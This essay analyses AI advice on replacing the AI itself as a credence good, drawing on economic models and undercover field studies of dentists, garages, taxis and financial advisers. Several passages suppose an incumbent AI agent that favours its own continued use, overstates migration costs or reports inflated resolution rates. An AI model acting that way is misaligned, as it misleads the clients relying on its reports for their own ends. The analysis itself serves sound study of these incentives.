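# Credence-goods economics when an incumbent AI system advises on its own replacement

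## Why advice on replacing an AI system is a credence good

A credence good is a good or service whose buyer cannot judge, even after buying it, whether it was what they needed. Car repair, surgery and legal advice are the usual examples. The seller both diagnoses what the buyer needs and sells it, so a buyer who cannot check the diagnosis has to trust that they need what is sold. An organization that asks an AI system whether to replace that system is in much the same position.

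Suppose a company runs its customer support on an AI agent, a program that answers customers' messages and passes the hard ones to staff. A rival offers a similar agent at a lower price. The manager has no engineer to spare, and the present agent has handled the company's conversations for two years, so the manager asks it what moving would cost, whether the rival's system is any good, and how well it is doing now. The company is the client, the agent in use is the incumbent, and the rival's agent is the candidate. Each agent has a vendor, the company that sells access to it, and the incumbent's vendor loses the account if the client leaves.

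Business buyers already use AI to research and buy software. *In the Answer Economy, Don't Win the Click — Win the Answer* (2026), a survey of 1,076 software buyers by the software-review company G2, found that 71% rely on AI chatbots at some point in their research. In another G2 survey, *AI Is Making Software Easier to Find and Harder to Buy* (2026), 61% used or planned to use AI agents in buying software, and estimating total cost of ownership was among the most common uses, at 51%. These figures cover any use of AI in a purchase and do not separate out buyers who consulted the product they were considering replacing.

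### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when a buyer learns their quality. Buyers can judge a search good, such as clothes, by inspecting it in the shop, but they have to use an experience good, such as wine, to judge it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use. Car repair is the standard case. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, points out that new brake shoes work equally well whether or not the old ones had worn out. The driver therefore cannot tell from the car's braking whether the repair was needed. Bad outcomes can mislead too. A tooth that starts to hurt may have been sound at the last check-up, so the pain does not prove that the dentist neglected it.

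Credence goods differ from experience goods in how their value depends on quality. With an experience good such as wine, each increase in quality makes the good worth more to the buyer. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) explain in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that the buyer of a credence good gets the full value from any sufficient quality and nothing extra from higher quality. For example, a car that needed only a small repair runs the same after a large one as after a small one. They list software provision among their prime examples, along with repairs, medical treatment and taxi rides in an unknown city.

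Economists also use the term in a second sense, which *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017) distinguishes from the first. In this sense, buyers know what they want, such as organic vegetables, but would find it expensive to check that they got it. Replacement advice mainly fits the first sense, because the client does not know whether it needs a new system. It also fits the second a little, because the client may struggle to tell how well its present system works.

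### Diagnosis, treatment and three ways to cheat

An expert seller handles both diagnosis (finding out what the client needs) and treatment (supplying it). Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, use a car with a leaking cooler to show what can go wrong when one person does both.

- Undertreatment is supplying a service too small to solve the client's problem. The cooler needs replacing, the mechanic changes only the gasket, and within days the cooler leaks again.
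- Overtreatment is supplying a larger service than the problem requires. A new gasket would have done, and the mechanic fits a new cooler.
- Overcharging is billing for a larger service than the expert supplied. The mechanic changes the gasket and puts a cooler on the invoice.

Undertreatment and overtreatment waste resources. Overcharging at first only moves money from client to expert, but it does wider damage once clients who fear it delay repairs or avoid the market.

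Health economics has a related concept, supplier-induced demand, which is demand that exists because the supplier's advice moved the client away from what an informed client would choose. Johnson (2014), in *Physician-Induced Demand*, traces the concept to work by Robert Evans in 1974 and gives a stricter definition by Thomas McGuire, under which a physician induces demand only by steering the patient "against the physician's interpretation of the best interests of the patient". McGuire's definition excludes honest mistakes. The first definition, which *Comparison of health care utilization among patients affiliated and not affiliated* also follows, depends only on what a fully informed patient would have refused. It is easier to apply to an AI adviser because nobody has to establish what the system took the client's interests to be.

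### What the incumbent can see and the client cannot

Migration cost is everything the client spends or loses in moving from the incumbent to the candidate. For the support company, that means rebuilding its refund and escalation procedures, reconnecting the order and billing systems, retraining staff, and some weeks of worse service. An incumbent with access to its own settings and logs could list which procedures run every day, which have gone unused for a year, and which exceptions somebody added after a complaint. Most of this information belongs to the client, which could in principle read it all but hasn't. The incumbent's information advantage therefore comes more from the effort of reading the records than from secrecy, and it disappears if the vendor has built the agent to have access only to the current conversation.

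The incumbent's advantage is smallest in judging the quality of the alternatives. Its logs contain its own failures, which are a fair guide to what a better system would have to do well. But it knows only what its training data included about the candidate or what it can look up, and some of that is probably out of date. The client is hardly better off, and list prices do not help much because vendors define a solved conversation differently. TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem* cites an analyst, Craig Durr, for prices per solved conversation of $0.99 at Intercom, $0.50 at HubSpot, and $1.50 or $2.00 at Zendesk depending on commitment, with no agreed standard for "solved". Intercom's pricing page for its agent Fin treats a conversation as resolved if the customer stays silent for 24 hours after the last answer. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*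 sets the wait at 72 hours and adds another AI evaluation to check that the answer was relevant.

The client's dashboard shows present performance by the vendor's measure, in which a customer who gave up looks the same as a satisfied one. TechTarget notes that the party that picks the measure also sends the invoice. Intercom openly states that the client pays $0.99 if a frustrated customer simply leaves after an answer from Fin. It does not charge when Fin detects the frustration and hands over to a person, and it cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. An incumbent that can read the full text of the conversations has better evidence about which customers went silent because they had been helped than a manager who reads the dashboard's percentage.

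What the client can find out afterwards depends on which way it decides.

| Question to the incumbent | What the client sees later if it stays | What the client sees later if it switches |
|---|---|---|
| Migration cost | Nothing | The bill for the move, though not how much of it was avoidable |
| Quality of the candidate | Nothing beyond what anyone can read | The candidate's results with the client's own customers |
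| Performance of the incumbent | A continuing record, on the vendor's measure | The old record, but not how the incumbent would have done from then on |

### The outcome the client never sees

One of the two columns is emptier than the other, and an example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose the support company handles 20,000 conversations a month. The incumbent resolves 60% of them and the candidate would resolve 75%, or 3,000 more. Each additional resolution would save $6 of staff time after the vendor's fee, for a total of $18,000 a month. Switching would actually cost $90,000 and pay for itself in five months. The incumbent's estimate is $360,000, which raises the payback period to 20 months. The company approves only projects that pay back within a year, so it keeps the incumbent.

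Over the next twelve months, the company's resolution rate stays at 60% and it gets no migration bill, so nothing it sees contradicts the advice. It is $126,000 worse off than if it had moved (twelve months of savings, less the cost of the move), but its accounts don't record the loss. If the incumbent had instead underestimated the cost at $20,000, the company would have moved, spent $90,000, and known within months that the estimate was wrong.

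Overestimating the cost of replacing a system prevents the replacement that would reveal the error, while underestimating it leads to one. This holds whether or not the adviser is honest. Even if an adviser overestimated as often as it underestimated, a client that reviewed its past advice would find mainly the underestimates, and might well conclude that the adviser favoured replacement too much.

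Undertreatment is the kind of cheating that car owners can detect most easily, but it is one of the hardest kinds to detect when a client is deciding whether to replace an AI system. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, assume that a client can at least observe whether the problem still exists. The owner of an undertreated car can tell that it is still broken. A support system that resolves 60% of conversations when 75% was available does not look broken to the client.

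A client that switches does not get a clean comparison either. Kerschbamer and Sutter observe that a repaired car may fail a few weeks later for unrelated reasons or because the driver neglected it. Similarly, a new support agent may perform badly in its first month because the product was faulty or the client's own staff botched the set-up. The client also cannot see what improvements the old vendor would have shipped. Still, it has a record from each system and can compare them cautiously, whereas a client that stayed has only the incumbent's record unless it paid for a trial of the candidate on part of its traffic.

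### The three kinds of cheating in replacement advice

Undertreatment here means recommending a patch when the client needs a replacement. The incumbent suggests rewriting the help articles or adjusting its instructions, the client does so, and the underlying weakness remains. This is also the clearest case of supplier-induced demand in this setting, although Balafoutas and Kerschbamer treat that term as another name for overtreatment. In medicine the two usually coincide because the doctor sells more by treating more. The incumbent's vendor sells more by keeping the account, so bad advice can create demand for another year of the same system even when the recommendation is to do very little.

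Overtreatment is recommending customization that the client does not need, such as more procedures, more integrations or a larger plan. The extra work may function perfectly, so the client has no reason to question it. Unlike a needless car part, it also raises the true cost of a later migration, because each new integration would have to be rebuilt. Advice to switch when a patch would have been enough is also overtreatment, though the rival's vendor gets the money.

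The counterpart of overcharging is reporting better performance than the system delivers. If the client pays a flat fee, this only resembles overcharging, in that the client pays for 75% and gets 60%. If the client pays per resolved conversation, it is literally overcharged, because each conversation wrongly counted as resolved adds a charge to the invoice. Vendors that charge by the token, the fragment of a word that language models read and write, could also overcharge by misreporting the number of tokens. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the user could not know, because the model runs on the provider's hardware and the user sees only the finished output. The vendor could do this without the model's involvement.

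### Where the analogy is loose

The incumbent's vendor can sell patches and customization, but only a competitor supplies the largest treatment, replacement. A mechanic who finds a ruined cooler, by contrast, can sell the owner a new one. The incumbent is closer to a surgeon whose patient asks about a drug that another doctor prescribes.

The terms undertreatment and overtreatment also apply only when services can be ranked so that each larger one does everything the smaller one does. Patch, customization and replacement can roughly be ranked this way, but rival support agents often cannot, because one may handle refunds better and another Portuguese. When options differ in kind rather than level, Balafoutas and Kerschbamer use "mistreatment" for a service that does not fit the client's needs, which is a better term for advice that steers a client to the wrong rival.

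Dulleck and Kerschbamer set aside differences in experts' ability to diagnose because such differences are not specific to credence goods. An analysis of AI advice cannot set them aside for long, because the incumbent may be wrong about the migration cost or ignorant of the candidate without having any motive to mislead. Its advice would still be a credence good, since the defining feature of a credence good is the client's inability to judge the service. But because the error may be innocent, a wrong recommendation is weak evidence of cheating.

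The last difference is in who sets the price and keeps the profit. In the formal theory, the expert does both and also chooses the treatment. Erlei and Meub (2026) applied this arrangement to AI in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, where language models act as the sellers and set the prices. When an incumbent advises a manager on its own replacement, its vendor, not the model, sets the price and receives the payment. A contract that changes what the vendor earns will therefore change the advice only if the vendor's earnings influence what the model recommends.

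## The standard model of experts who sell what they diagnose

In the standard model of credence goods, an expert's advice depends entirely on what the expert earns from each recommendation. Dulleck and Kerschbamer built the model because experts cheated in some earlier models and were honest in others, and it was hard to tell which assumptions explained the difference. They found that even selfish experts give clients the right service if a few conditions hold. Most of the frauds and inefficiencies in the earlier literature reappear when one of those conditions fails.

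### The model and its four conditions

A client has either a large problem or a small one, and knows the odds but not which one it has. A large service solves either problem, while a small service costs the expert less but solves only the small one. The expert posts a price for each service, and the client sees the prices and decides whether to come. The expert then diagnoses the problem, supplies one of the services and charges one of the two prices. Because the prices are posted first, the client can work out from them what the expert will want to do.

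Prices alone get every client the right service under three conditions, each of which prevents a different failure: clients are alike, they go through with treatment after the diagnosis, and either liability or verifiability holds.

- Clients are alike if they all have the same chance of a large problem and put the same value on a solution. If they differ and the expert has market power, the expert can post several price lists and sell an honest diagnosis only to some of them. Clients who probably have a small problem pay well for a real diagnosis, while the rest buy the large service at a bargain price without one. If clients differ in how much they value a solution, some of them get undertreatment instead. Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede that clients are never exactly alike in practice, but the harm disappears when competition keeps prices near cost.
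- Commitment means that a client who has had a diagnosis accepts treatment from the same expert. Without it, some clients may pay for a second diagnosis elsewhere.
- Liability rules out undertreatment, because the expert must supply a service that solves the problem.
- Verifiability rules out overcharging, because the client can see which service the expert supplied.

If neither liability nor verifiability holds, the expert always supplies the small service and charges for the large one. Clients foresee this and buy only if the price is low enough to justify the risk. If no such price covers the expert's costs, the market collapses, as in George Akerlof's 1970 "lemons" model.

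### The market in numbers

Dulleck and colleagues designed a small market for experiments on the model, and Erlei and Meub reused it with language models. Four experts compete for four clients, and half of all problems are large. A solved problem is worth 10 to the client. The large service costs the expert 6 and the small one costs 2. Prices are whole numbers from 1 to 11. A client who stays out of the market gets 1.6. The following calculations use Erlei and Meub's version, in which an expert without clients gets nothing.

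If every client gets the right service, each visit costs 4 and creates a gain of 6 on average. The four clients and four experts then earn 24 in total, which is the most this market can produce.

Suppose first that there are no rules. Whatever the diagnosis, the expert earns most by supplying the small service and charging the price of the large one, and clients expect this. If that price is p, a client gains 10 − p when the problem is small and loses p when it is large, which averages 5 − p. Staying out is worth 1.6, so clients come only if p is at most 3.4, or 3 in whole numbers. Experts also undercut each other down to 3, but no further, because a price of 2 would leave them no profit. Each client gains 2 on average and each expert earns 1, for a total of 12 across the market. Clients still come, but every large problem goes unsolved and half of the possible gain is lost.

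Verifiability forces the expert to charge for the service it actually supplied. The expert's choice then depends on the markups, meaning each price less its cost, and there are three kinds of price list to compare:

- If the large service has the higher markup, the expert always supplies it. The lowest profitable price is 7, and the client gains 10 − 7 = 3.
- If the small service has the higher markup, the expert always supplies that. The lowest profitable price is 3, and the client gains 5 − 3 = 2.
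- If the markups are equal, the expert has no reason to prefer either service and supplies the one the client needs. At prices of 3 and 7, the client pays 5 on average, always gets a solution, and gains 5.

Clients go where they gain most, so an expert with unequal markups attracts nobody. Competition forces all four experts to post prices of 3 and 7. Each earns 1, and the total is 24.

With liability but no verifiability, the expert must solve every problem but can charge either price. It supplies the small service for small problems, since the large one would cost 4 more without bringing in more money. It always charges the higher price. Clients therefore consider only that price, and each gains 10 minus the price. The average cost of solving a problem is 4, so competition drives the price down to 5. Each client gains 5, each expert earns 1, and the total is again 24. Every client with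 a small problem pays the price of the large service, but this overcharging wastes nothing. The single price works like insurance, with the expert making 3 on each small problem and losing 1 on each large one.

Honest treatment does not require competition between experts. Dulleck and colleagues also worked out the case where each client faces a single expert, who gets 1.6 if there is no trade. With no rules the market collapses, because a price of 3 would leave the expert only 1. With verifiability the expert posts prices of 6 and 10, and with liability the expert charges 8. Clients still get the right service, but the expert now earns 4 from each client, who gains only 2. A client asking about replacement is closer to this case, since it has only one incumbent to ask. If leaving would be expensive, the incumbent's vendor also has some market power, and differences between clients begin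 to matter.

### Why equal markups make an expert honest

The table shows what happens under verifiability when the price of the small service stays at 3, a markup of 1, and only the price of the large service changes.

| Price of the large service | Markup on the large service | What the expert supplies | Client's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | Always the small service | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | Whichever service the client needs | 5 |
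| 8 | 2 | Always the large service | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | Always the large service | 1 |

Cutting the price of the large service from 7 to 6 reduces the client's gain from 5 to 2, because the expert then prefers to sell the small service. The expert's choice depends on the diagnosis only when both services have the same markup.

Equal markups remove the expert's reason to cheat without adding a reason to be honest, so the model has to assume that an expert who earns the same either way will provide the right service, and that everybody knows this. Dulleck and Kerschbamer defend this assumption by noting that slight guilt about giving the wrong treatment would have the same effect. Without the assumption, the model has other equilibria, in which clients avoid certain equal-markup experts because they believe those experts would deliberately mistreat them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer consider these equilibria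 implausible.

When liability and verifiability both hold, the markup on the large service only has to be no higher than the markup on the small one, because liability already prevents undertreatment.

Some real prices come close to equal markups. Many garages charge the same hourly rate for every job, and travel agents earn similar margins on whatever they book. But Dulleck and Kerschbamer doubt that the result describes ordinary repairs. People worry that a garage will sell them a new engine when a fuse would do, even when they can see which part was replaced and would refuse to pay if the car did not run. In the model this cannot happen, because the garage would make as much on the fuse as on the engine. In reality, customers would resent that margin on a fuse and tell their friends. For a garage with more work than it can handle, equal profit per hour is enough to remove the incentive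 to oversell. This is easier to arrange, so Dulleck and Kerschbamer half-seriously recommend experts with long queues. In laboratory experiments, too, verifiability helped clients much less than the model predicts.

### When the client can ignore the advice

Commitment is a reasonable assumption when diagnosis and repair are hard to separate, for example when a mechanic has already opened the gearbox. It does not fit replacement advice, because the incumbent cannot carry out the replacement and the manager can disregard its report. Economists call such advice cheap talk, a message that has no direct effect on the sender's payoff and leaves all the receiver's options open.

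Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that a lack of commitment alone does not undo the honest, equal-markup outcome, because prices close to cost give clients no reason to look elsewhere. Being free to ignore the expert also limits a client's losses from bad advice, but only if the client has a decent alternative. At prices of 3 and 7, a client who always ordered the large service would gain 3, compared with 5 under honest advice, so it could lose at most 2 from bad advice.

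The support company from the earlier example has no such alternative. Its payback rule lets it spend at most a year's savings, $216,000, on the move, and the incumbent's estimate is well above that. A manager who suspects the estimate is too high still does not know whether the true cost is under the limit, and ignoring the estimate would mean approving the project without one.

*Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (Hu and Lei, 2023) suggests that monitoring an adviser may help clients less than one would expect. In its model, the expert publicly chooses a diagnostic test and reports the result, and the client then buys any treatment or none. The expert's credibility is the probability that a monitor forces the expert to report truthfully. Otherwise, the expert can report anything. If the expert sets the prices, greater credibility generally benefits only the expert, who can charge more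 for advice that clients believe. If somebody else sets the prices, the client's best possible outcome is the same at every level of credibility.

The reason is that the expert can adjust the test. Suppose the large treatment is more profitable and the client needs persuading to buy it. An expert who has to be truthful only half the time may need a perfectly accurate test to be believed. An expert who always has to be truthful can choose a less accurate test that classifies half of small problems as large. Either way, half of the clients with small problems hear that they have large ones, so clients learn equally little.

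An incumbent's choice of performance measure could have the same effect. The incumbent can report a resolution rate that counts every silent customer as satisfied, and the figure will pass a client's audit. In Hu and Lei's model, equal margins work better than monitoring because an expert who profits equally from either treatment is willing to disclose everything.

### When the diagnosis may be wrong

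The three predictions also assume that diagnosis is free and always correct. An incumbent will often misjudge the cost of a migration that nobody has attempted, and the computing time needed to read two years of records costs money.

*The role of diagnostic ability in markets for expert services* (Liu, Rasch and colleagues, 2025) allows for experts who make mistakes. Treatments are verifiable, as in the second prediction, but a low-ability expert diagnoses correctly only with probability q, which is at least one half. Under the paper's formulas, an expert in the market above who follows its diagnosis solves all the small problems and a share q of the large ones, at an average cost that is still 4. The average gain per client, shared between client and expert, is 1 + 5q. This is 6 for a perfect diagnosis and 5 for one that is right 80% of the time. Supplying the large service to everybody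 yields a gain of 4 without any diagnosis, so an expert who is right less than 60% of the time does better to ignore its findings.

The required accuracy is higher when large problems are rare, and the need to replace a working AI system may well be rare in any given year. If only one client in ten needs the large service, giving everybody the small one yields 7 per client, and following the diagnosis is better only if it is right more than about 86% of the time. An honest incumbent whose diagnoses were less accurate than this would serve its clients best by always telling them to patch the system and stay. Its recommendations would then be identical to those of an incumbent biased towards staying.

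Diagnostic errors also make it less clear what an honest expert should do when it earns the same whatever it recommends. It could follow its diagnosis, or it could recommend whatever is best for the client given how unreliable the diagnosis is. Liu and colleagues find that an efficient outcome is always possible under the second rule, but not always under the first. An incumbent following the second rule would account for the uncertainty in its migration estimate before recommending anything.

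Greater ability does not guarantee better advice, either. When clients cannot tell good diagnosticians from poor ones, Liu and colleagues find equilibria in which even the perfect diagnostician sells everybody the same treatment, so a modest improvement in the weaker experts' skill has no benefit. Baumann and Rasch (2023), in *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets*, find that even when clients can consult another expert, the benefit of experts getting better at recognizing small problems may be canceled out by more frequent fraudulent recommendations of large treatments.

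### When the adviser has no markup of its own

Equal markups can reassure clients only if clients know the expert's costs as well as the prices. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call this "obviously a very strong assumption". Liu and colleagues describe Hilger's 2016 extension of the model, in which clients cannot observe costs. Clients then can no longer tell from prices which experts will be honest, and mistreatment occurs in a wide range of markets. The buyer of an AI system is usually in this position, knowing what the vendor charges but not what the service costs to run.

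The vendor's markups on the recommendations are unequal because it earns nothing more once the client leaves. If the vendor wrote the advice to maximize its own profit, it would never recommend replacement, and a client who understood this would learn nothing from a recommendation to stay.

The incumbent AI system writes the advice but earns nothing whatever the client does. Its markups are all zero and therefore equal, so the standard model predicts honest advice. That prediction depends solely on the assumption that an indifferent expert will be honest. This is a mild assumption for a mechanic, because even slight guilt about lying is enough to keep an indifferent mechanic honest. An AI system's advice could instead depend on the vendor's instructions, a habit acquired in training or a tendency to favour its own continued use. Only evidence about how such systems behave can show which of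 these matters.

The model's predictions change if the client knows what the adviser is trying to achieve. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, considers language models acting as experts under a written objective. Suppose the objective is to maximize the combined payoff of expert and client. For a large problem, the large service yields 10 − 6 = 4 in total, while the small one loses 2. For a small problem, the small service yields 8 and the large one 4. The expert therefore supplies the right service in both cases, but it may still overcharge, since a higher price only moves money between the two parties. If clients can see this objective, the prediction even without rules is the same as under liability, with a price of 5 and a total of 24. If the objective is instead to give both sides equal payoffs, the expert posts prices of 6 and 8 and treats clients honestly,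 and each side earns 3 on average. Clients who cannot see the objective assume that the expert is selfish, so the no-rules prediction returns.

Maximizing the combined payoff is a riskier objective for an AI system advising on its own replacement. In Erlei's market, the client pays an expert whose payoff is part of the total. A client that replaces its AI system pays a rival vendor, whose profit is not part of the total. An incumbent that maximized the combined payoff of its own vendor and the client would recommend staying whenever the vendor would lose more from replacement than the client would gain.

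## How human experts steer clients, from surgery to car repair

Field studies of doctors, dentists, repairers and taxi drivers largely confirm that experts tend to recommend whatever earns them more. But most of the dentists and taxi drivers whom researchers tested did not cheat, although the standard model predicts that every expert will cheat without liability or verifiability. Field studies must also allow for the possibility that an expert who recommends the wrong service may have made an honest mistake, which the basic model assumes does not happen.

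### Telling induced demand from real need

If doctors who are short of patients create work for themselves, as Robert Evans's idea of supplier-induced demand holds, people should get more treatment in places with more doctors. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, review early studies that found this pattern for surgeons and dentists. But the pattern does not show that anybody gave bad advice, because doctors may settle where people are sicker, and patients may go more often when appointments are easy to get.

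The results also conflict. *How does market competition affect supplier-induced demand?* contrasts Taiwanese data, in which induced demand fell as a specialty gained doctors, with Japanese data, in which hospitals did more MRI scans when more neighbouring hospitals owned scanners. Such studies are hard to compare because researchers cannot control how doctors and patients interact.

Insurance raises the same problem. Insured patients receive more care, and Kerschbamer and Sutter list four possible reasons:

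- People who expect to need care are more likely to buy insurance.
- Insured patients ask for more because they pay less of the cost.
- Doctors who have the patient's interests at heart choose more expensive care when it costs the patient little.
- Doctors profit from selling more and expect less resistance from a patient who is not paying.

Only the fourth explanation involves steering for the doctor's own gain. Economists call this second-degree moral hazard. Ordinary moral hazard is carelessness about costs that somebody else bears, and in the second-degree kind the seller takes advantage of the buyer's carelessness. Patients get some benefit from the extra care under the second and third explanations, but under the fourth it may be useless or harmful.

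Lu's 2014 experiment separates the last two explanations. Doctors in Chinese hospitals were told that a patient was insured or uninsured, and that the patient would buy the drugs from them or elsewhere, with both details assigned at random. Doctors who expected a share of the drug money wrote prescriptions that cost 43% more for insured patients than for uninsured ones. Doctors with nothing to gain treated both groups alike. If the doctors had been looking after their patients' interests, insurance should have affected the prescriptions whether or not they expected a share.

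### What happens when doctors' earnings change

Another way around the problem is to study a change in doctors' earnings that is unrelated to patients' health. Gruber and Owings used the fall in American birth rates in the 1970s, which reduced obstetricians' income. They found that obstetricians partly made up for the loss by shifting towards caesareans, which were more profitable than normal deliveries. Clemens and Gottlieb used a reform of Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, that consolidated its regional payment areas and so changed fees by different amounts in different places. Doctors supplied more care where fees rose more. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer add that the response was strongest for services that leave a lot to the doctor's discretion.

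Baker's study of Medicare data from 1999 to 2005 found that doctors who were not radiologists ordered many more MRI scans once they had bought a scanner and could bill for the scans themselves. In Japan, some doctors sell the drugs they prescribe and others only prescribe. Iizuka found that only the sellers' choices followed the markups on the drugs, though the sellers also gave up some profit to keep their patients' costs down.

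These studies show that money affects treatment, but Gottschalk and colleagues point out that aggregate data cannot show that the extra treatment was inappropriate. A higher fee might lead doctors to provide care that patients already needed.

Patients who know more get different treatment. A Swiss study by Domenighetti and colleagues found that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. The chance of a caesarean also depends on whether the woman has a relative who is a doctor, who can judge the advice, or a lawyer, who can help her sue. But doctors may also want different care than other people do, or pay different prices for it, so the Swiss comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment.

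Currie and colleagues ran such an experiment in Chinese hospitals that paid doctors a kickback on the medicines they prescribed. They sent in students who all described the same flu-like symptoms. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to 64% of those who said nothing more and to 39% of those who showed they knew about antibiotic misuse.

### Dentists

Undercover studies avoid much of the identification problem because the researchers know in advance what the right service is. Gottschalk and colleagues recruited a man in his twenties with minor decay that had not gone beyond the enamel. Swiss guidelines advise against filling such a tooth, and four dentists who examined him for the researchers independently agreed. In 2016 he visited 180 randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich with the same X-ray and asked each for a recommendation and a cost estimate.

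Fifty of the dentists, or 28%, recommended between one and six fillings. Their estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs (about $550). Together they named 13 different teeth.

Idle capacity had the clearest influence on whether dentists recommended a needless filling. Those who recommended fillings could offer an appointment after 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for the rest, and each extra day of waiting was associated with a drop of about one percentage point in the chance of a needless filling. This fits Dulleck and Kerschbamer's half-serious advice to choose experts with long queues. The number of dentists nearby made no difference. Waiting times varied widely whether an area had many dentists or few, which suggests that the older studies used a poor measure of how short of work a doctor was when they counted the doctors nearby.

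Dentists with higher prices were no more likely to overtreat. Gottschalk and colleagues explain that a dentist with an empty chair gains from any profitable filling, however small the profit. Practice owners, who keep the profit, were about 16 percentage points more likely to recommend a filling than employed dentists, though the statistical evidence is weak. Dentists who displayed their price level, as the law requires, were about 16 percentage points less likely to recommend one, but this may only be because people who follow one rule tend to follow others.

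The researchers also varied the patient's clothes and whether he mentioned sending his X-ray to a website where dentists give free opinions.

| Patient's appearance | No mention of the website: fillings recommended | Website mentioned: fillings recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap clothes, old backpack | 17 of 45 (38%) | 12 of 45 (27%) |
| Suit, expensive watch | 9 of 45 (20%) | 12 of 45 (27%) |

The researchers were surprised that the man in the suit fared better, since he could more easily have afforded the fillings. Mentioning the website had no statistically significant effect. The antibiotics experiment had a clearer result, probably because the right answer was a general fact about flu that any patient could know, whereas a dentist can explain away a stranger's opinion about one particular tooth.

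### Garages and computer shops

The economist Henry Schneider drove a car with a loose battery cable, low coolant and a missing tail-light to garages and asked for a thorough inspection. Over 91 visits, according to Kerschbamer and Sutter, mechanics made completely unnecessary repairs in about 30% of cases and missed at least one of the planted defects in about 80%. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that, in the same study, more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. The two figures for unnecessary repairs may be compatible, since the first counts visits and the second counts repairs. Managerial Econ's *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012) describes 40 of the garages. Only 27 of them reported the loose cable, although Schneider had told the mechanics that the car sometimes failed to start, and only 11 mentioned the coolant.

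On some visits Schneider had moving boxes in the back of the car and said he was leaving town. On others he gave a local address and said he was looking for a regular mechanic. The prospect of repeat business lowered the average diagnosis fee from $59.75 to $37.70 but did not improve the diagnosis or change the repairs recommended.

Rasch and Waibel found much less cheating in data that the German Automobile Association collected from 134 garages. Only 4.5% charged for a repair they had not done, although this figure covers only one kind of overcharging and excludes overtreatment. Garages in financial trouble overcharged more often, as did garages near a motorway exit, where more customers are passing through.

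Computer repair allows a cleaner test, because researchers can plant a fault that any professional should recognize. In *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter used a broken memory module, which produced an unambiguous error message. Undercover clients took identical computers to 61 Austrian repair shops, about a quarter of the country's total. Every client asked for a bill, and a randomly chosen group added that they needed it for an insurance claim.

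Mentioning insurance raised the average repair price from €70 to €129. A university IT department then inspected the computers to see what the shops had done. About a third of the increase came from unnecessary work and parts, which occurred only when the client had mentioned insurance. The rest came from working time, as shops billed insured clients for about 30 minutes more on a job that takes 10 to 15 minutes. The researchers later asked 15 repair shops why, and most answered that insured customers care less about keeping costs down.

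A client who claims some knowledge does not necessarily pay less. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, loosened the memory modules in laptops and sent them to shops in five German cities. The right repair was to push the modules back in, with no new parts. A laptop in this state beeps, and a website that interprets the beeps lists a memory fault as the most likely cause and a main-board fault as the next. Some clients told the shop one of these diagnoses as a guess. A correct guess hardly lowered the price, and a wrong one raised it substantially. Other clients named a price limit, and a limit high enough for a main-board repair more than doubled the bill, though the bill stayed far below the limit. Since clients cannot tell a correct guess from a wrong one, they do better on average not to share their guesses.

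Choosing the shop carefully worked better. Shops with good reviews on the review site Yelp charged less when Yelp classed those reviews as reliable, and more when it had flagged them as doubtful.

The *Electronics Repair Study*, a trial registered for May to November 2026, extends this work to 60 repairs at 30 shops in 12 European countries. Its undercover clients either name the repair they need or say they have no idea what is wrong. The researchers will compare the two prices at each shop, which would directly measure how much more clients pay when they don't know what is wrong.

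### Taxis

Taxi rides in an unfamiliar city make it easy to tell the kinds of cheating apart. A detour is overtreatment, and a false surcharge or the wrong tariff is overcharging. For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013), three researchers carrying hidden GPS loggers took taxis one after another from the same stand in Athens to the same destination. The first named the destination in Greek. The second did too but added that he did not know the city, and the third said the same as the second, but in English. Greek taxi tariffs are the same nationwide, so a driver could expect a Greek from out of town to know the tariff but not the route, and a foreigner to know neither.

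Over 348 rides, taxi drivers took longer detours with the foreigner and the non-local Greek than with the local. They overcharged the foreigner on 23% of rides and the Greek speakers on 6%. Overcharging added about €3, or a quarter of the fare, while detours cost less than €1 on average. The drivers therefore cheated each passenger mainly in ways the passenger could not check, although some may have been more willing to cheat a foreigner.

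The 2011 version of *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, based on 174 rides, reported longer detours and slightly more overcharging for passengers dressed as businessmen. In the published version, the passenger's apparent income had no effect.

Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter ran a follow-up, *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market* (2013), in which all passengers said they were new to Athens and asked for a receipt. Half added that their employer would reimburse the fare. Over 256 rides, this group was about 13% more likely to pay too much, and Kerschbamer and Sutter give 17% for the final sample of 400 rides. Detours did not increase. A detour takes the passenger's own time, which no employer refunds, but a reimbursed passenger has little reason to argue about the bill.

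### Advisers with a commission to earn or a customer to keep

In most of these studies, the expert gains by doing more work. The vendor of an incumbent AI system gains mainly by keeping the account, so advisers who depend on commissions or repeat business are a closer comparison. Mullainathan and colleagues sent undercover clients to financial advisers and found that the advisers tended to recommend products that suited their own interests, such as those with high commissions. In a similar study of life insurance in India, agents commonly recommended whatever raised their commission, and as few as 5% of recommendations were suitable.

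*How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) studied emission inspections in California, where a garage decides whether a car passes. Motorists were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it, and garages that failed more cars attracted fewer customers overall. An inspector who wants repeat business therefore has a reason to report that nothing needs to change.

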